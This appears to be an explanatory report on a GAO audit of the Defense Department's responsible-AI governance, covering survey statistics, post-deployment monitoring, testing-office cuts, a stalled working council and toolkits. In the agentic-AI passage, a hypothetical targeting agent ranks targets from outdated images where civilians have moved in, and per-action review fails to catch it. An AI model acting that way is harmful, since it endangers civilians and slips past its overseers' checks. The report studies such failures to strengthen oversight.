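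Conversely, a project official could truthfully have reported alignment if the project's only relevant requirement was that "the system shall be consistent with the Responsible AI tenets". Testers could not fail a system on that requirement because it specifies nothing to measure. The project would be among the six in GAO's results, but it could be less safe than some of the other four.

Other projects may have had few requirements of any kind because they were at an early stage. DOD had anticipated this difficulty, and one task in the Pathway was to write additional guidance on applying the tenets to early research and engineering. A team may also buy a finished product with AI features the team did not ask for, as when another federal agency bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot.

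The four answers are therefore weak evidence about whether the systems were reliable or properly controlled, but much better evidence about whether the teams applied the requirements tenet. If an official knows of no requirement that reflects the tenets, either the team has not applied the requirements tenet or it has applied it in a way the official cannot recognize. DOD intended neither, except where a project was too new to have requirements. GAO could distinguish these cases by reading the four projects' requirements documents and checking whether each contains limits that a tester could use.

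### What ten answers can support

Four of ten would be compatible with a wide range of true shares even in a random sample. Suppose that an unknown share *p* of all DOD's AI projects had no aligned requirements. The chance that exactly *k* of ten randomly drawn projects would be in that group is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* projects from ten. A standard 95 percent interval leaves out values of *p* that would make a result as extreme as the observed one too unlikely. If *p* were 12.2 percent, four or more such projects would turn up in only 2.5 percent of samples. If *p* were 73.8 percent, four or fewer would turn up in only 2.5 percent. Those two values are the ends of the interval, which for DOD's 378 reported projects means anywhere from about 46 to about 279.

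The governance results have the same uncertainty. If the ten projects were a random sample, nine of ten would give an interval of about 55 to nearly 100 percent, and seven of ten about 35 to 93 percent. These ranges overlap too much for the survey to establish whether oversight bodies are more common than oversight activities across DOD.

Because GAO did not draw its sample at random, the true shares could lie outside these ranges. The sample gives the Army the same weight as the much smaller Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The share without aligned requirements could be higher elsewhere if these were projects their components were proud of, or lower if they were unusually new or experimental. A larger sample chosen the same way would have the same problem. With random selection, GAO would need about 75 of the 378 projects to estimate the share to within ten percentage points.

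## Operational risk and monitoring after deployment

Software that meets its requirements at delivery can still fail later if the weather, the users or the enemy change. Six of the ten officials GAO surveyed said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know, EconoTimes reports.

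### Risks that teams found, and risks they did not

The six projects that reported risks are not necessarily more dangerous than the four that did not, because teams mostly find risks by looking for them. A team that has written down "may confuse tractors with armored vehicles in snow" can test the software in snow or warn its operators. The six answers are therefore mildly reassuring, although they do not show how serious the risks were or whether anyone acted on them.

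The other four answers are harder to interpret. An office might have searched carefully and found no risk worth recording, which is believable for a tool that sorts maintenance records. It might also never have searched, or have been too early in the project to know where anyone would use the system. A careful search is unlikely to find no risk in target recognition, because every recognizer makes some errors and an enemy has good reason to cause more. Some of the four offices probably had not searched very hard, but that is a guess based on the kinds of project in the survey. GAO could learn more by asking each office when it last assessed risk and what it changed as a result.

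The date matters because a list of risks becomes outdated. For systems in use, Tradewind AI's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the online version of CDAO's voluntary toolkit, includes regular risk assessments and a procedure for spotting unintended uses.

### Why "don't know" is different from "no"

An official who answers "no" is reporting that a system will go without monitoring. "Don't know" could mean that the official hasn't seen an existing plan, or that nobody has decided whether to monitor the system.

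Leaving the monitoring plan undecided is a problem because monitoring takes preparation. Engineers have to build the system to record its outputs, the contract has to give the government access to those records, and someone has to fund analysts to check them. These are harder to add after fielding, especially if a vendor owns the model and reveals little about it.

The seven positive answers also warrant caution, because they are forecasts and because "continuous monitoring" could mean anything from checking that a server is running to comparing the software's outputs with what was on the ground. Only such a comparison would directly measure a loss of accuracy.

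If six of the ten officials reported risks and seven expected monitoring, at least three must have given both answers, and at most three could have reported risks without knowing whether anyone would monitor the system. Any such projects would be the most worrying, because their teams already had an idea of what could go wrong.

### How monitoring works

GAO lists continuous monitoring separately from design, development and deployment in its framework of practices for accountable AI. For software that marks armored vehicles in drone images, it could work like this:

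1. The system logs every output, along with the image, time, place, model version and the operator's response. It also keeps images in which it marked nothing, since any missed vehicles will be there.
2. Analysts take a sample of the images and find out what was really in them. Engineers call this the ground truth.
3. The analysts calculate the error rate in the sample and compare it with the rate from testing.
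4. If the errors reach a threshold that the team set in advance, an alarm sounds.
5. A named person decides whether to suspend the system, restrict it or carry on.

A project that completes only the first step has an archive that investigators could use after an accident, but nobody would get a warning beforehand.

Civilian organizations also find it difficult to monitor AI systems after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), catalogs the gaps, barriers and open questions. It draws on three workshops that NIST held with practitioners in 2025 and on a literature review. A summary by the consultancy iason lists problems with detecting drift (a model's performance changing over time), collecting reliable ground truth and managing logs scattered across several systems,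 as well as cost, shortages of expertise and misaligned incentives. Incentives could be misaligned in a military program because the office that would have to pay for monitoring is also the one that a bad result would embarrass.

### A worked example: new camouflage

This example uses invented numbers, but the problem is realistic because the projects in GAO's survey included target recognition and counter-camouflage. A recognizer misses 5 percent of targets in tests, then 20 percent after the enemy changes its camouflage. Analysts check its work in batches of 50 confirmed targets, and an alarm sounds if it missed six or more.

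The formula used earlier for the ten survey answers also applies here, with *p* as the miss rate and 50 targets instead of ten projects. The chance of an alarm is the sum of the formula's results for every number of misses from six to 50.

At the old miss rate, analysts would expect 2.5 misses in 50 targets, and an alarm triggered by six or more misses would sound falsely 3.8 percent of the time. At the new rate, they would expect ten misses, and the alarm would detect the change 95.2 percent of the time.

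With only ten confirmed targets, no threshold comes close to that performance.

| Confirmed targets | Alarm sounds at | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of catching the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 or more misses | 4% | 95% |
| 10 | 1 or more misses | 40% | 89% |
| 10 | 2 or more misses | 9% | 62% |
| 10 | 3 or more misses | 1% | 32% |

To keep false alarms at 4 percent or less with ten targets, the team has to wait for three misses, and it then overlooks the new camouflage about two times in three. If it reacts to a single miss, it catches most changes but has a false alarm in two batches out of five, and operators would probably soon learn to ignore the alarm.

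A unit that confirms ten targets a week needs five weeks to reach 50, during which the recognizer may be missing one target in five. The unit could instead check each week's ten targets separately and raise an alarm if the recognizer missed three or more. Over five weeks, this would catch the change about 86 percent of the time, with about a 6 percent chance of a false alarm. It is somewhat less reliable than checking one batch of 50, but the warning could come in the first week.

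Even with the better alarm, a team that checks 50 targets every week would get about two false alarms a year, so an alarm should trigger an investigation rather than automatically switch the system off.

Suspending the recognizer may not be the right response to a real change either. If analysts working without it would miss 30 percent of the targets, a recognizer that misses 20 percent is still worth having. The person in charge could keep it in use, tell analysts about the new camouflage and have engineers retrain the model. That person needs to know how well the unit performs without the software and to have the authority to act before the next mission. The governable principle calls for an off switch, but someone still has to decide who may use it.

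The new camouflage could also mean repeating the senior review for an autonomous weapon. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, another part of the toolkit, quotes the rule on this in Directive 3000.09, which extends to major changes in the enemy's expected countermeasures. The rule is of little use without monitoring or good intelligence to detect those changes.

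### Ground truth in combat

The example assumed 50 confirmed targets, but confirming them may be the hardest part. Unlike a bank that uses AI to approve loans and eventually learns which borrowers repaid, a drone unit may never learn what was under the trees. The enemy controls the ground and may have put out decoys, the vehicles move, and a strike can destroy the evidence. Analysts can look at the images again, but they may miss the same camouflaged vehicles that the software missed.

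Finding missed targets also takes far more work than checking the software's marks. In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 vehicles were armored. At that rate, analysts would have to examine about 50,000 randomly sampled vehicles to find 50 armored ones.

Estimating the miss rate only from targets the unit happens to confirm can make it look far too low. Suppose the enemy has 100 vehicles in its new camouflage, and the software marks 80 and misses 20. Crews follow up the marks, so they confirm half of the marked vehicles but only a tenth of the missed ones. The analysts then have 40 hits and two misses, a miss rate of 4.8 percent. That is slightly better than the test result, although the true rate has quadrupled to 20 percent. More data of the same kind would make the analysts more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

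A unit without ground truth can still get some information by tracking how many vehicles the software marks per flight, the software's confidence scores, and whether new images differ from the training images. But these signals are ambiguous. Fewer marks could mean better camouflage or that the enemy has left, and a vehicle the software misses entirely may leave no confidence score to examine.

A more dependable method would be for the unit to cover some of its own vehicles in the new camouflage, record where they are and fly the drone over them. Fifty such trials, at different places and times of day, would give the analysts a sample they could trust. The unit would first have to know that the camouflage exists and copy it reasonably well, so this method is better for measuring a suspected problem than for discovering an unexpected one.

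### Agentic AI

Analysts can judge a target recognizer's outputs one at a time, but with agentic AI, which also featured in GAO's survey, they may have to judge a whole chain of actions, such as searching a database, choosing images, running other software and drafting a recommendation. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one such tool and on persistent concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

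Small error rates add up over a chain of actions. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions per task, any single error spoils the result, and errors are independent. If one action in 400 goes wrong, about 5 percent of tasks fail. If one in 100 goes wrong, about 18 percent fail. This change is nearly as large as the one in the camouflage example, but even at the higher rate, someone who checked 50 separate actions would more likely than not see no errors. To check 50 complete tasks, reviewers would have to judge 1,000 actions. Real agents will not fit this calculation exactly, since they sometimes correct their own mistakes and sometimes build on them.

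A chain of actions can also go wrong when each action looks acceptable. For example, a commander might ask an agent for target options. The agent retrieves yesterday's images, which it has permission to use. It correctly matches a building to a list of enemy command posts, then ranks the options by how quickly aircraft can reach them, as instructed. But overnight the enemy has left and civilians have moved in. A reviewer who checked each action against the rules would find nothing wrong. The reviewer would have to look at the whole task to see that the agent relied on old images for a decision that needed new ones.

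Ground truth is also less clear when a system recommends targets than when it detects an armored vehicle, which is either in the image or not. Experienced officers may disagree about which of five target options was best, and nobody finds out what would have happened with the four that the commander rejected. An agent may also take different steps each time it does the same task, so the team has no fixed sequence to compare with its test results.

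Speed makes all this worse. If an agent produces options in seconds and a person needs ten minutes to follow its reasoning, the commander must either act before anyone has reviewed that reasoning or give up much of the speed. Limiting what the agent can do is a partial solution. Software can block it from using certain databases or sending an order without human approval, and can raise an alarm whenever it tries. These limits work without ground truth, but they would not have caught the agent that used the old images, because it broke no rule.

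### Testing before fielding and DOD's test office

Monitoring is a second chance to find faults that testing missed. Testing comes in two main forms. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that developmental testing examines whether a system complies with its contract and reaches its key performance targets. Operational testing measures whether typical users can accomplish a mission with the system in its intended environment. Operational testers could have tried the recognizer against every kind of camouflage known at the time, but not against a pattern the enemy had not yet invented.

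The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, the name of both an official and an office) independently oversees operational testing of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983. In December 2024 it issued *DOD Manual 5000.101*, which sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A separate office published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025. That office acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods and tools are still emerging.

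DOT&E lost most of its staff soon afterward. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to eliminate redundant functions and any that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that the number of authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Only 106 of the original 126 positions were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

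DOT&E's list of programs to oversee shrank as well, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian position rose from about 2.1 to about 3.8, using the January staffing level. This is only a rough measure of workload, since the positions include administrative staff and leave out military personnel. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO they had received more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

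Two of the changes may matter especially for AI. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Judging by its name, the directorate was a likely place for work on AI testing. The article also reports that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for new weapons, and that staff feared the military services could use this route to avoid operational tests. AI projects that prioritize speed would be obvious candidates for the middle tier, although GAO's figures cover all kinds of weapons.

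GAO has strong evidence that DOT&E's capacity fell, because the staffing numbers and the oversight list come from the office's own data. Its evidence that weapons have become less safe is weaker, consisting largely of warnings from staff whose office had just lost most of its positions. Defense News points out that GAO did not confirm any case of a fielded weapon with an undetected fault. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation, and GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. The staff's warning is still plausible, because an expert with twice as many programs will probably examine each one less closely, and any faults missed as a result may not show up until troops use the weapons.

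Less testing also makes monitoring harder. The alarm in the camouflage example depended on knowing from tests that the recognizer normally misses 5 percent of targets. If testers had tried the recognizer only in easy conditions and reported a 1 percent miss rate, analysts might have blamed the enemy for errors the software had been making from the start.

Outsiders also have less access to test results. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that DOT&E removed all its public reports from its website. In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report and asked DOD when it would restore the missing reports (U.S. Senate, 2026).

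## The council's pause and the difficulties four components described

DOD's components are supposed to use the Responsible AI Working Council to share knowledge, such as how to write requirements for target recognition or monitor it in the field, and to coordinate tasks that involve several of them. The council held no meetings from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four components told GAO about problems they had during that time.

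### What the council is for

The Deputy Secretary created the council in May 2021, in the same memorandum as the tenets. The Department of Defense described it as an "initial" working body to ensure input and coordination across the department. Its members are colonels, Navy captains or civilians of similar rank, from 18 organizations:

- the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, the Joint Staff and Special Operations Command
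- the six under secretaries' offices, which handle acquisition, budget, intelligence, policy, personnel and research
- DOT&E, the Inspector General, the General Counsel and the office that evaluates the cost of programs
- the offices for privacy, data and information technology

Six of the ten components GAO surveyed had or shared a seat on the council, since the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy and the Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force. Cyber Command and the three defense agencies were not listed as members, but they could join if CDAO's predecessor approved.

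GAO describes the council as a forum to discuss and resolve Responsible AI issues. DOD needs one because CDAO writes the guidance and each component carries it out separately. If each of the 18 organizations had to contact the other 17 directly, 153 pairs of offices would have to keep in touch (18 × 17 / 2). A regular meeting can replace most of those contacts if members bring something useful to it. Colonels are well placed to share information and divide up work, but they probably can't settle a dispute between two services over money or authority.

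The council's first assignments were all due in 2021. It had to draft the Pathway by late August, recommend changes to how DOD buys AI by late September, and present a plan for building a skilled workforce by 1 October. The memorandum did not set a meeting schedule and left the council's future role for the Pathway to define.

In CDAO's 2022 interview *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, Staheli, then in charge of Responsible AI, credited the council with shaping the department's direction. She expected it to keep identifying "bright spots" and "pain points", and said that with the Pathway's adoption, DOD had "formalized the governance construct". But almost four years later, GAO found that the council had no charter. Staheli may have meant that the Pathway assigned each task to a named office, which formalizes the work but does not require those offices to meet.

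### The pause and CDAO's reasons for it

CDAO officials acknowledged the gap to GAO, according to Bot Mutiny. They blamed competing priorities, and EconoTimes names two: a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. The pause could have lasted about seven to eleven months, because the date given, "late 2024," is imprecise.

CDAO was still doing Responsible AI work when it chose the toolkit over council meetings, and the toolkit may even have been a better use of a small staff's time. But CDAO made that choice on behalf of 18 organizations, and the components lost a regular opportunity to tell it what they needed, including from the toolkit.

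Neither the change of administration nor CDAO's reorganization could have started the pause, though either could have affected how long it lasted. The meetings had already stopped when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. They resumed in August 2025, the same month DOD moved CDAO under the research and engineering office. GAO began its audit in September 2024 and was working on it throughout the pause.

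In November 2024, at about the time the pause began, the DoD Inspector General's office recommended that CDAO publish a plan for how it and the components would work together on performance measures for AI. DOD supplied a plan, so the components had some written direction on joint work during the pause, though it couldn't cover questions that came up later.

### What officials said they struggled with

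Bot Mutiny describes the problems in two of the four components. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work from the Pathway, and Air Force officials had trouble obtaining other components' practices while building their own governance structure. Bot Mutiny, EconoTimes and NPR do not identify the other two components or their problems.

The Joint Staff needed other organizations to act. For example, one of its Pathway tasks was to draft a memorandum on changing the joint requirements process to accommodate Responsible AI, though it is unclear whether this was the task that gave it trouble. The services would have to follow the changed process, so the Joint Staff would want to hear their objections before finishing the draft. It could ask each service separately, but if the Army and Navy wanted different wording, it would have to relay proposals between them. In a meeting, the two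 could work out a compromise directly.

The Air Force mostly needed information. Its staff might, for example, want to know who should sit on an AI oversight board and which projects the board should review. Nine of the ten components in GAO's survey had established oversight bodies or begun to, so several could probably have supplied a draft or described a mistake to avoid. The difficulty would be finding out which ones could help. A council meeting is one way to do that, but a shared folder or a list of contacts might work nearly as well.

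### Whether the pause caused the difficulties

The officials' statements show that the difficulties arose while the council was not meeting and that the officials thought collaboration would have helped, but not that the pause caused the difficulties or that a meeting would have resolved them. Almost any problem that involves several offices would benefit from collaboration, and an official is unlikely to say otherwise to an auditor who asks.

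DOD also appears to have had coordination problems before the pause. In March 2022, while DOD was preparing the Pathway with the council's help, GAO reported that the department had not clearly defined its components' roles in working together on AI. Having an active council had evidently not been enough to fix this. Other changes in 2025 could also have made cooperation harder. DOT&E, a council member, lost most of its staff after May, so a Joint Staff officer seeking its advice might have struggled to get any even if the council had been meeting.

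Even so, the pause probably did some harm. The Air Force's complaint is specific and concerns help the council existed to provide. Air Force officials may have spent weeks looking for practices they could have asked for in one meeting. It is less certain that the pause hurt the Joint Staff, because a meeting would have helped only if the other members were willing to do their share of the work.

GAO could learn more by asking what happened after the council resumed meeting in August 2025. If the Air Force soon obtained the practices it wanted, the pause was probably a large part of its problem. If it was still searching a year later, the cause was more likely something else, such as components having written nothing down or being unable to share what they had. CDAO still listed 29 Pathway tasks as unfinished in April 2026, but without comparable counts from before and during the pause, it's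 unclear from that number whether the meetings made a difference.

The survey of ten projects also can't show whether the council's pause contributed to the unaligned requirements that four officials reported. Officials gave nearly all their answers during the pause, and there is no earlier or later round to compare them with. Some of the requirements may also predate the pause. If a team wrote them in 2023, the council's absence in 2025 can't explain what was left out.

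### What a charter would change

According to Bot Mutiny, GAO concluded that the council "is at risk of lapsing again" because it has no charter that sets out roles, responsibilities or meeting frequency. A charter is a short governing document that normally also covers a group's purpose, membership and how it makes decisions.

For example, a charter could have required the council to meet every quarter, allowed the Army's representative to call a meeting if CDAO did not, and required that a record of each meeting go to an under secretary. Under those rules, a pause as long as the one in 2024 and 2025 would have meant at least two missed meetings. The under secretary would have noticed the missing records, and the Army's representative could have called a meeting while CDAO was busy with the toolkit. With no charter, CDAO could postpone meetings indefinitely without breaking a rule or having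 to explain why.

The argument draws on GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023), which lists eight leading practices for collaboration, whether between agencies or between components of one agency. The table compares these practices with what is publicly known about the council.

| Practice | The council's position |
|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | The Pathway's 64 tasks give members a shared list of work. |
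| Ensure accountability | CDAO keeps records of which tasks are finished. |
| Bridge organizational cultures | CDAO issued a common vocabulary for data and AI in September 2023. |
| Identify and sustain leadership | CDAO leads, but the 2021 memorandum names only its predecessor, which DOD dissolved in 2022. |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | No charter defines them for the council. |
| Include relevant participants | The 2021 list has 18 organizations and allows others to join. |
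| Leverage resources and information | Other work took priority over the meetings in 2024. |
| Develop and update written agreements | The memorandum and the Pathway exist, but a charter does not. |

A charter would directly address the difficulties with roles and the written agreement. It could also help with leadership by specifying who takes over when CDAO is busy or DOD reorganizes it. It would do little about resources unless DOD also provided staff.

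GAO checked and updated the 2012 practices by reviewing academic literature, interviewing nine specialists and six award-winning senior executives, and searching 58 of its earlier reports for examples of the practices in use. This is reasonable evidence that experienced people find written agreements useful, but weaker evidence that a charter keeps a group going, because GAO did not compare groups with charters to similar groups without them. Groups with committed leaders may be more likely both to write a charter and to keep meeting.

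GAO also acknowledges that a collaborative group may need to change as its focus shifts, or to close once it has achieved its goal or if its members can't agree on one. A lapse is therefore not always a failure. But the council had not reached the point of closing, since much of the Pathway was unfinished and CDAO itself restarted the meetings. If DOD later decides that the council is no longer needed, a charter with a review date would let DOD close it deliberately and assign the remaining work to someone else.

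Experience with more formal arrangements suggests that a charter may not be enough. The law requires the White House budget office to work with agencies to set shared four-year goals. In GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026), people who had run or studied these goals under three administrations said that the framework often helped define who owned a problem and created energy around shared priorities. They also described uneven attention from leaders and too little staff and money to sustain the work. These are opinions about cooperation between whole agencies, so they apply only loosely to a council of colonels in one department. But if goals required by law can lose momentum for lack of staff, the council could too.

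### The new recommendation and one from 2022

In the first of its two October 2026 recommendations, GAO called for CDAO to issue a charter defining the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency. DOD agreed but had not carried it out as of 22 October. Eisner asked the Pentagon when it planned to act on the recommendations and received no response. GAO set no completion date, according to EconoTimes.

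This kind of document can take years to finish. In its March 2022 report on DOD's AI strategies, GAO recommended that the department finalize guidance and agreements on who does what when its organizations collaborate on AI. DOD agreed. It has since implemented the report's six other recommendations, including those on the contents of future AI strategies and on common terminology, but the recommendation on collaboration is still open.

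DOD planned to meet it with two documents. The first was a charter establishing CDAO's authority, which is separate from the charter that the council lacks. CDAO issued its own charter in November 2024, more than two years after the Deputy Secretary's deadline. The second was a "capstone" directive that would define the components' roles in AI collaboration. It is probably the overdue policy that the Inspector General had expected to implement CDAO's charter.

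CDAO had not published the capstone by August 2025, when DOD reorganized the office and ordered an update to the charter. A year later, officials told GAO that they were still coordinating both documents and expected to finish by April 2027, about five years after GAO made the recommendation. In October 2026, GAO also suggested that Congress consider intervening on AI collaboration, among other subjects.

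The council's charter should be much easier to write than the capstone, because it covers one group and its meetings, while the capstone has to divide responsibility for AI across the whole department. CDAO could issue the charter first and revise it later. But if officials decide that the council's roles must match those in the capstone, the charter may have to wait until at least spring 2027. Until the charter is issued, the council will meet only as long as CDAO keeps making time for it.

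## Shared resources, expertise and staff

Project teams can also get help with the guidelines outside the council. Eisner reports that officials told GAO they would be better able to use AI responsibly with more access to expertise about the guidelines or to staff who know them. She does not say how many officials said this.

The answer is weak evidence of a serious shortage, because people rarely turn down an offer of help, but it does suggest that published guidance had not been enough. When the survey opened in June 2025, CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit had been public for 19 months and its generative AI toolkit for six. Either the toolkits had not reached these officials, or the officials still had questions that they needed a knowledgeable colleague to answer.

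### The Responsible AI Toolkit

CDAO announced the toolkit on 14 November 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023), CDAO's Responsible AI Division created the toolkit with the council and with experts from universities, industry and government. They built on existing frameworks, including NIST's framework for managing AI risk and worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies.

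The toolkit is a web application with questions, advice and links to software. A team picks labels that describe its project, and the application filters the material to match. It also shows which role is best placed to answer each question, so a program manager does not need to know how the developers chose their training data or find the person who does.

At the center is a six-step assessment called SHIELD, an acronym of the steps' names, which Tradewind AI lists. For the Army team in the earlier examples, which wants software to mark armored vehicles in drone video, the steps might go like this:

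1. *Set Foundations.* The team works out which principles and risks matter for its project. It writes "statements of concern", which are short factual statements of a risk, such as "the training images include few vehicles in snow". A companion guide to AI risk helps it look for others.
2. *Hone Operationalizations.* The team turns each concern into something it can measure, such as the share of vehicles the software misses in snow.
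3. *Improve & Innovate.* Engineers collect winter images and retrain the model.
4. *Evaluate Status.* The team measures the miss rate again and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. *Log for Traceability.* Someone records what the team found, what it changed and who accepted the remaining risk.
6. *Detect via Continuous Monitoring.* After deployment, analysts check whether the software still performs as it did in tests.

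Tradewind AI includes some searching questions, such as how the team will measure error rates and failure modes, and what the risks are of using a system for something other than its original purpose. The second question would be useful if the Army later moved the software from a surveillance drone to a gunner's sight.

A team can start at any stage of its project, although CDAO advises even small teams to go through every step. A two-person team may find that hard to fit in.

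The toolkit also links to about 70 software tools, most of them open-source products from outside DOD. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* does not endorse them, and staff must get the normal approvals before using one. CDAO expected its Responsible AI team or the council to develop or acquire replacements for many of them, but the team is now very small.

CDAO describes the toolkit as a "self-evaluation resource", which limits how much a completed assessment can prove. The team that writes the statements of concern also has to address them, so it will finish sooner if it writes fewer. An honest team could learn a lot from the exercise, but for an outsider, a finished assessment is more useful as a record to question than as evidence that the system is safe.

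### The generative AI toolkit

CDAO released a second toolkit on 11 December 2024 for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The toolkit puts into practice a DOD memorandum on governing such systems. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), it shares the first toolkit's structure and much of its content, but has new or modified questions and 33 additional tools. It also has a prescreening guide to help users decide whether generative AI is the right technology for the job.

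Suppose a supply unit wants a chatbot to tell it how many spare engines a depot holds. Prescreening should rule this out, because a database search gives the exact number and a chatbot might produce a false one. If the unit wants to find recurring faults in 500 mechanics' notes, generative AI makes more sense.

The unit would then work through the questions in order of the product's life cycle. During design, it would decide which notes the model may read. In testing, it could compare the model's summaries with the original notes and count the faults in the summaries that no mechanic had reported. Before putting the system into use, it would choose someone to check a sample of summaries each month. These are examples of what a unit might do, since the toolkit leaves the details to the project.

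CDAO officials blamed the council's pause partly on work on a generative AI toolkit, but that does not explain most of the pause very convincingly. CDAO had published this toolkit by mid-December 2024, and the council did not meet again until August 2025, although some work remained, such as merging the new material into the web application.

### Classified networks and proprietary models

The Marine Corps' survey response about missing tools in the classified environment is consistent with the toolkit's page, where CDAO lists the toolkit as accessible at "IL2" and "IL5". These impact levels are DOD's grades for how sensitive the information on a cloud system may be. IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, and IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified information. Secret information requires IL6, which the page does not list.

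Marines working on a secret project can read the toolkit's questions on an unclassified computer, but they can't type answers about a classified sensor into an unclassified web application. They also can't run the linked software on classified images until someone approves it and installs it on the right network. They would have to keep their own records and find their own testing tools, although the toolkit was meant to save them that work.

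This gap may matter more now than when the Marine Corps answered the survey. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported on agreements to put commercial AI on the department's classified networks. Unless CDAO adds a classified version of the toolkit, more teams will be in the Marines' position.

The Air Force's obstacle was the lack of transparency in contractors' proprietary models. For example, a team that buys a closed model for recognizing vehicles can't check whether the training images included snow. It also can't tell whether the vendor trained the model on the same public images the team is using to test it, which would inflate the results.

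The team can partly make up for not knowing the training data by testing the model on images of its own that the vendor has never seen. But such a test only measures how often the model fails in the conditions the team thought to try, and knowing the training data would help the team choose other conditions to test.

| Task | What gets in the way | What sharing could do |
|---|---|---|
| Record an assessment of a secret system | The toolkit's page lists no classified version | One copy on a secret network could serve every component with access to it |
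| Run a testing tool on secret images | Nobody has approved the tool for that network | Components could reuse each other's security reviews, although the network's owner may still have to agree |
| Trace a model's training data | The vendor does not disclose it | A proven contract clause could help with the next purchase but not change a signed contract |
| Measure a closed model's error rate | The team may lack suitable test images | Components could pool images and results |
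| Find out why a closed model made an error | The vendor does not reveal how the model works | Very little, unless another component has negotiated access |

Sharing would therefore help more with the Marine Corps' obstacle than with the Air Force's. DOD could remove most of the Marine Corps' obstacle by itself, because it owns the toolkit and controls its classified networks. Removing the Air Force's obstacle depends on what vendors will agree to and what the government is willing to pay.

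Failures of a closed commercial model on a secret network are hard to investigate because the government staff who see them can't examine the model's workings, and the vendor's engineers who understand those workings may not have the clearance to see the failures. Shared documents would not solve this problem. The contract would have to provide for engineers with clearances or give government staff enough access to investigate by themselves.

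### Lessons from buying AI

In April 2026, GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* that DOD was not prepared to share what it had learned from buying AI. The White House budget office had told agencies to share contract clauses and other useful knowledge through an online repository that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, would develop. DOD officials told the auditors they were not ready because department policy did not require anyone to collect lessons. The same was true of the three other agencies GAO examined on this point.

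GAO's evidence here is stronger than in the Responsible AI survey because it read the agencies' policies and confirmed that none had a formal requirement or process for documenting lessons consistently. Its interviews with officials covered only 13 hand-picked purchases, four of them by DOD.

DOD has lessons to share. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting with lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out which data and intellectual property rights the government needed. They reported writing more specific terms into later contracts, though they still wanted more training on the subject. They also gave several vendors relatively small contracts so they could test the products before committing to a larger purchase. Other teams could test a closed model the same way, even if the vendor revealed nothing about it.

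Components could also learn from each other about prices. The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle, and received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. Across the fleet, this would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposals and began looking for a cheaper kind of license. A Marine Corps buyer negotiating for similar software would benefit from knowing this before the first meeting with a vendor.

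Officials at all the agencies GAO selected said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI, and that contract terms an agency had already vetted would help. Officials in the Responsible AI survey wanted something similar but less specific. CDAO had planned to add standard contract language to its toolkit, so DOD had seen the need for it.

GAO recommended that DOD require officials to collect lessons systematically, including good contract clauses, and submit them to the repository. DOD agreed. The requirement might still produce a large collection of vague entries, because staff under time pressure will tend to write the minimum. The repository would be most useful if each entry quoted the clause and described how it worked out. Classified lessons would have to be stored elsewhere, and vendors may object to DOD circulating their prices.

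### Three people in ten positions

In a 2023 memorandum, DOD authorized ten Responsible AI positions at CDAO. They included roles for specialists in systems engineering, program management and AI ethics, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). By February 2026, CDAO had filled three of the ten. GAO did not identify the seven vacant positions, so it is unclear whether the division has, for instance, an ethicist.

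The ten positions belong to CDAO's Responsible AI Division. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) applies the figure to the office DOD chose in 2022 to oversee its responsible use of AI. A reader might take that to mean all of CDAO, which is much larger than the division.

Alissa Czyz of GAO told Eisner that three was "a very small number of folks" for a job that covers the whole department. As a rough estimate, if each person works 220 days a year, three people could spend less than two days a year on each of the 378 AI use cases that DOD had reported, even if they did nothing else. With all ten positions filled, they could spend about six days on each.

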